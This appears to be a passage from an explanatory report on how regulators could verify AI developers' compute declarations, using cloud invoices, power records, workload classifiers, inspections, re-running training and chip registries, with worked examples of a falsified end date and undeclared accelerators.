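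In mid-November 2026, Congress was still considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in its annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that this version allows "periodic" inspections, when only random or short-notice visits would stop an operator from moving equipment beforehand. Inspections are also just one of the permitted options, so the department could choose another.

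These measures would add little to a compute declaration. They concern chips outside the United States, but many of the developers who might have to declare a large run train their models inside the country. A location check dated June 5 by a clock the operator does not control could show that a chip was switched on and in the right building that day. It would not show whether the chip was training a model, running one for customers or idle.

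### Invoices, electricity and inspections

When a developer rents its accelerators, the cloud company has a financial reason to record their use accurately. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could support AI regulation, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) found that providers already record the type of hardware and the hours of use for billing. The researchers consider it highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter these records.

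In the June 20 case, a developer renting 20,000 accelerators would be billed for 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days, or about 53.3 million over 111 days. The developer would have to explain the extra 10 million. It could attribute them to a different job, because the invoice shows how long the developer had the chips but not what they computed.

Invoices don't help when a developer owns its cluster. Heim and colleagues want rules for cloud providers to also cover companies that supply their own computing, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by calling its work internal. But any records kept under those rules would still come from the operator.

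Records are also incomplete when a developer rents from several providers, because each provider records only its own customers' use. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of a legal threshold. A customer who split a training run across providers could stay below the warning level at each one, so someone would have to combine the totals.

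Providers also collect data, such as power use, network traffic and how busy each accelerator's cores and memory are, that could help a verifier judge what the chips were doing in the disputed three weeks. Large training runs are recognisable because tens of thousands of accelerators work at a steady rate, communicating regularly with each other and little with the outside world. A program trained on labelled examples can look for such patterns.

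Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using data from an MIT collection covering more than 3,000 jobs. Ansari makes a stronger claim, describing the same result as accuracy in identifying AI training.

Heim and colleagues also give reasons why accuracy might be lower in a commercial data centre. The researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and on only a few kinds of hardware. Even 95% accuracy may not be enough, because a provider that classified 2,000 jobs would make about 100 mistakes, and reporting an innocent customer to a regulator could have serious consequences. They suggest asking customers to declare the purpose of their jobs and investigating further when the classifier's confidence is low.

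The 95% figure applies to customers who were not trying to mislead anyone. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against workloads designed to resemble something else, and their accuracy falls when a run is spread across providers. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could disguise some of the patterns, though doing so would probably reduce performance.

Electricity records exist even where a developer owns its machines. A cluster of 20,000 accelerators, each drawing 1,200 watts (about the most that one Nvidia B200 gives off as heat), would draw 24 megawatts and use about 12 million kilowatt-hours over the three hidden weeks, not counting cooling and other equipment. Ansari notes that the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. This cluster would use 576,000 a day. If the site bought its power from a utility, the utility's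 meter would record when that demand ended.

High power demand after May 30 would contradict a claim that the cluster was idle, but not a claim that it had moved on to other work, because power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would wrongly identify training, and argues that regulators need such figures before they base decisions on the method.

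Inspectors could also visit the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing security cameras to check that none leave. It also recommends whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. An engineer who worked on the run until June 20 would know that the declared end date was wrong without relying on the operator's clock.

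Inspections require no new technology, but Ansari points out that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The most demanding form of AI audit in the literature combines short-notice visits with hardware checks, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. Its proponents say it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Re-running part of the training

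Invoices and electricity meters show how long the machines ran. A verifier can check whether they did the declared work by repeating some of it. Ansari traces this approach to proof-of-learning, a method by Jia and colleagues in which the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which training data it used between copies. The verifier starts from one copy, trains on the same data, and checks whether the result agrees with the next copy.

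Shavit's 2023 proposal adapts this to regulation. Inspectors take logs from a sample of chips and compare the hashes in them with a training transcript that the developer provides. The verifier can then check parts of the transcript. A cryptographic proof of the whole run could in principle avoid revealing the model, but Shavit considers such proofs too inefficient for training at this scale. Shavit suggests that the two sides do the checking on a neutral cluster they both trust.

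This evidence could expose a false end date. If the operator declared that training ended on May 30 but it continued until June 20, the copy of the weights from May 30 would differ from the finished model. The operator would have to explain the difference with a transcript that leaves out the last three weeks of training, and the verifier could test that explanation by rerunning the final part of the transcript.

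Re-running also gives a separate estimate of the compute, since the verifier can measure how many operations each part of the transcript requires. But re-running, like an operation count, does not show when the work was done, so the verifier would still need outside evidence such as the arrival times of the hashes.

Repeating even a small sample of a training run takes considerable resources. The declared run in the June 20 case used about $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so a neutral cluster of 1,000 accelerators with the same speed and utilisation would need about 18 days to repeat 1% of it. Building a cluster that rivals would trust with their models may be harder than paying for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this requirement "a tall order".

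The method is also still at the research stage. Ansari rates it "requires R&D" and reports that Shavit left developing secure and efficient protocols to future work.

### Accelerators missing from the declaration

A verifier can re-run only the work the developer discloses and can send puzzles only to chips it knows about. Neither method would reveal the 5,000 accelerators left out of the record in the earlier example, and neither would an accurate clock.

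The missing chips do not have to be in the same building. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents connected at ordinary internet speeds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples, even one such site would reach the European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 58 days.

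The same report recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Satellites can detect the heat from an undeclared site, but the site may still be hard to recognise. Chips, however, come through a narrow supply chain. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen facilities could make the most advanced chips in 2023. A registry could give each AI chip an identifier and follow it from manufacture through sale and use to destruction. If the registry showed that a developer had 20,000 accelerators but the developer had declared only 15,000, the verifier could ask where the other 5,000 were and how they were being used.

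Limiting the connections between chips could reduce the opportunity for hidden work. In one arrangement the report describes, chips can exchange data quickly within a group of 128 but only slowly with anything outside it. The slow connection can carry the text a finished model produces, but not the updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check these limits without seeing the developer's code. The limits would make it hard for chips that supposedly serve customers to contribute to a large training run elsewhere, but would not affect chips the inspectors had not found.

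Ansari rates a chip registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The verifier would still lose track of smuggled chips, although analysts can already use customs data to look for suspicious trade routes. Chips sold before the registry began would enter it only through owners' reports and inspectors' counts, so the verifier's list of chips now in use would depend partly on what operators chose to disclose.
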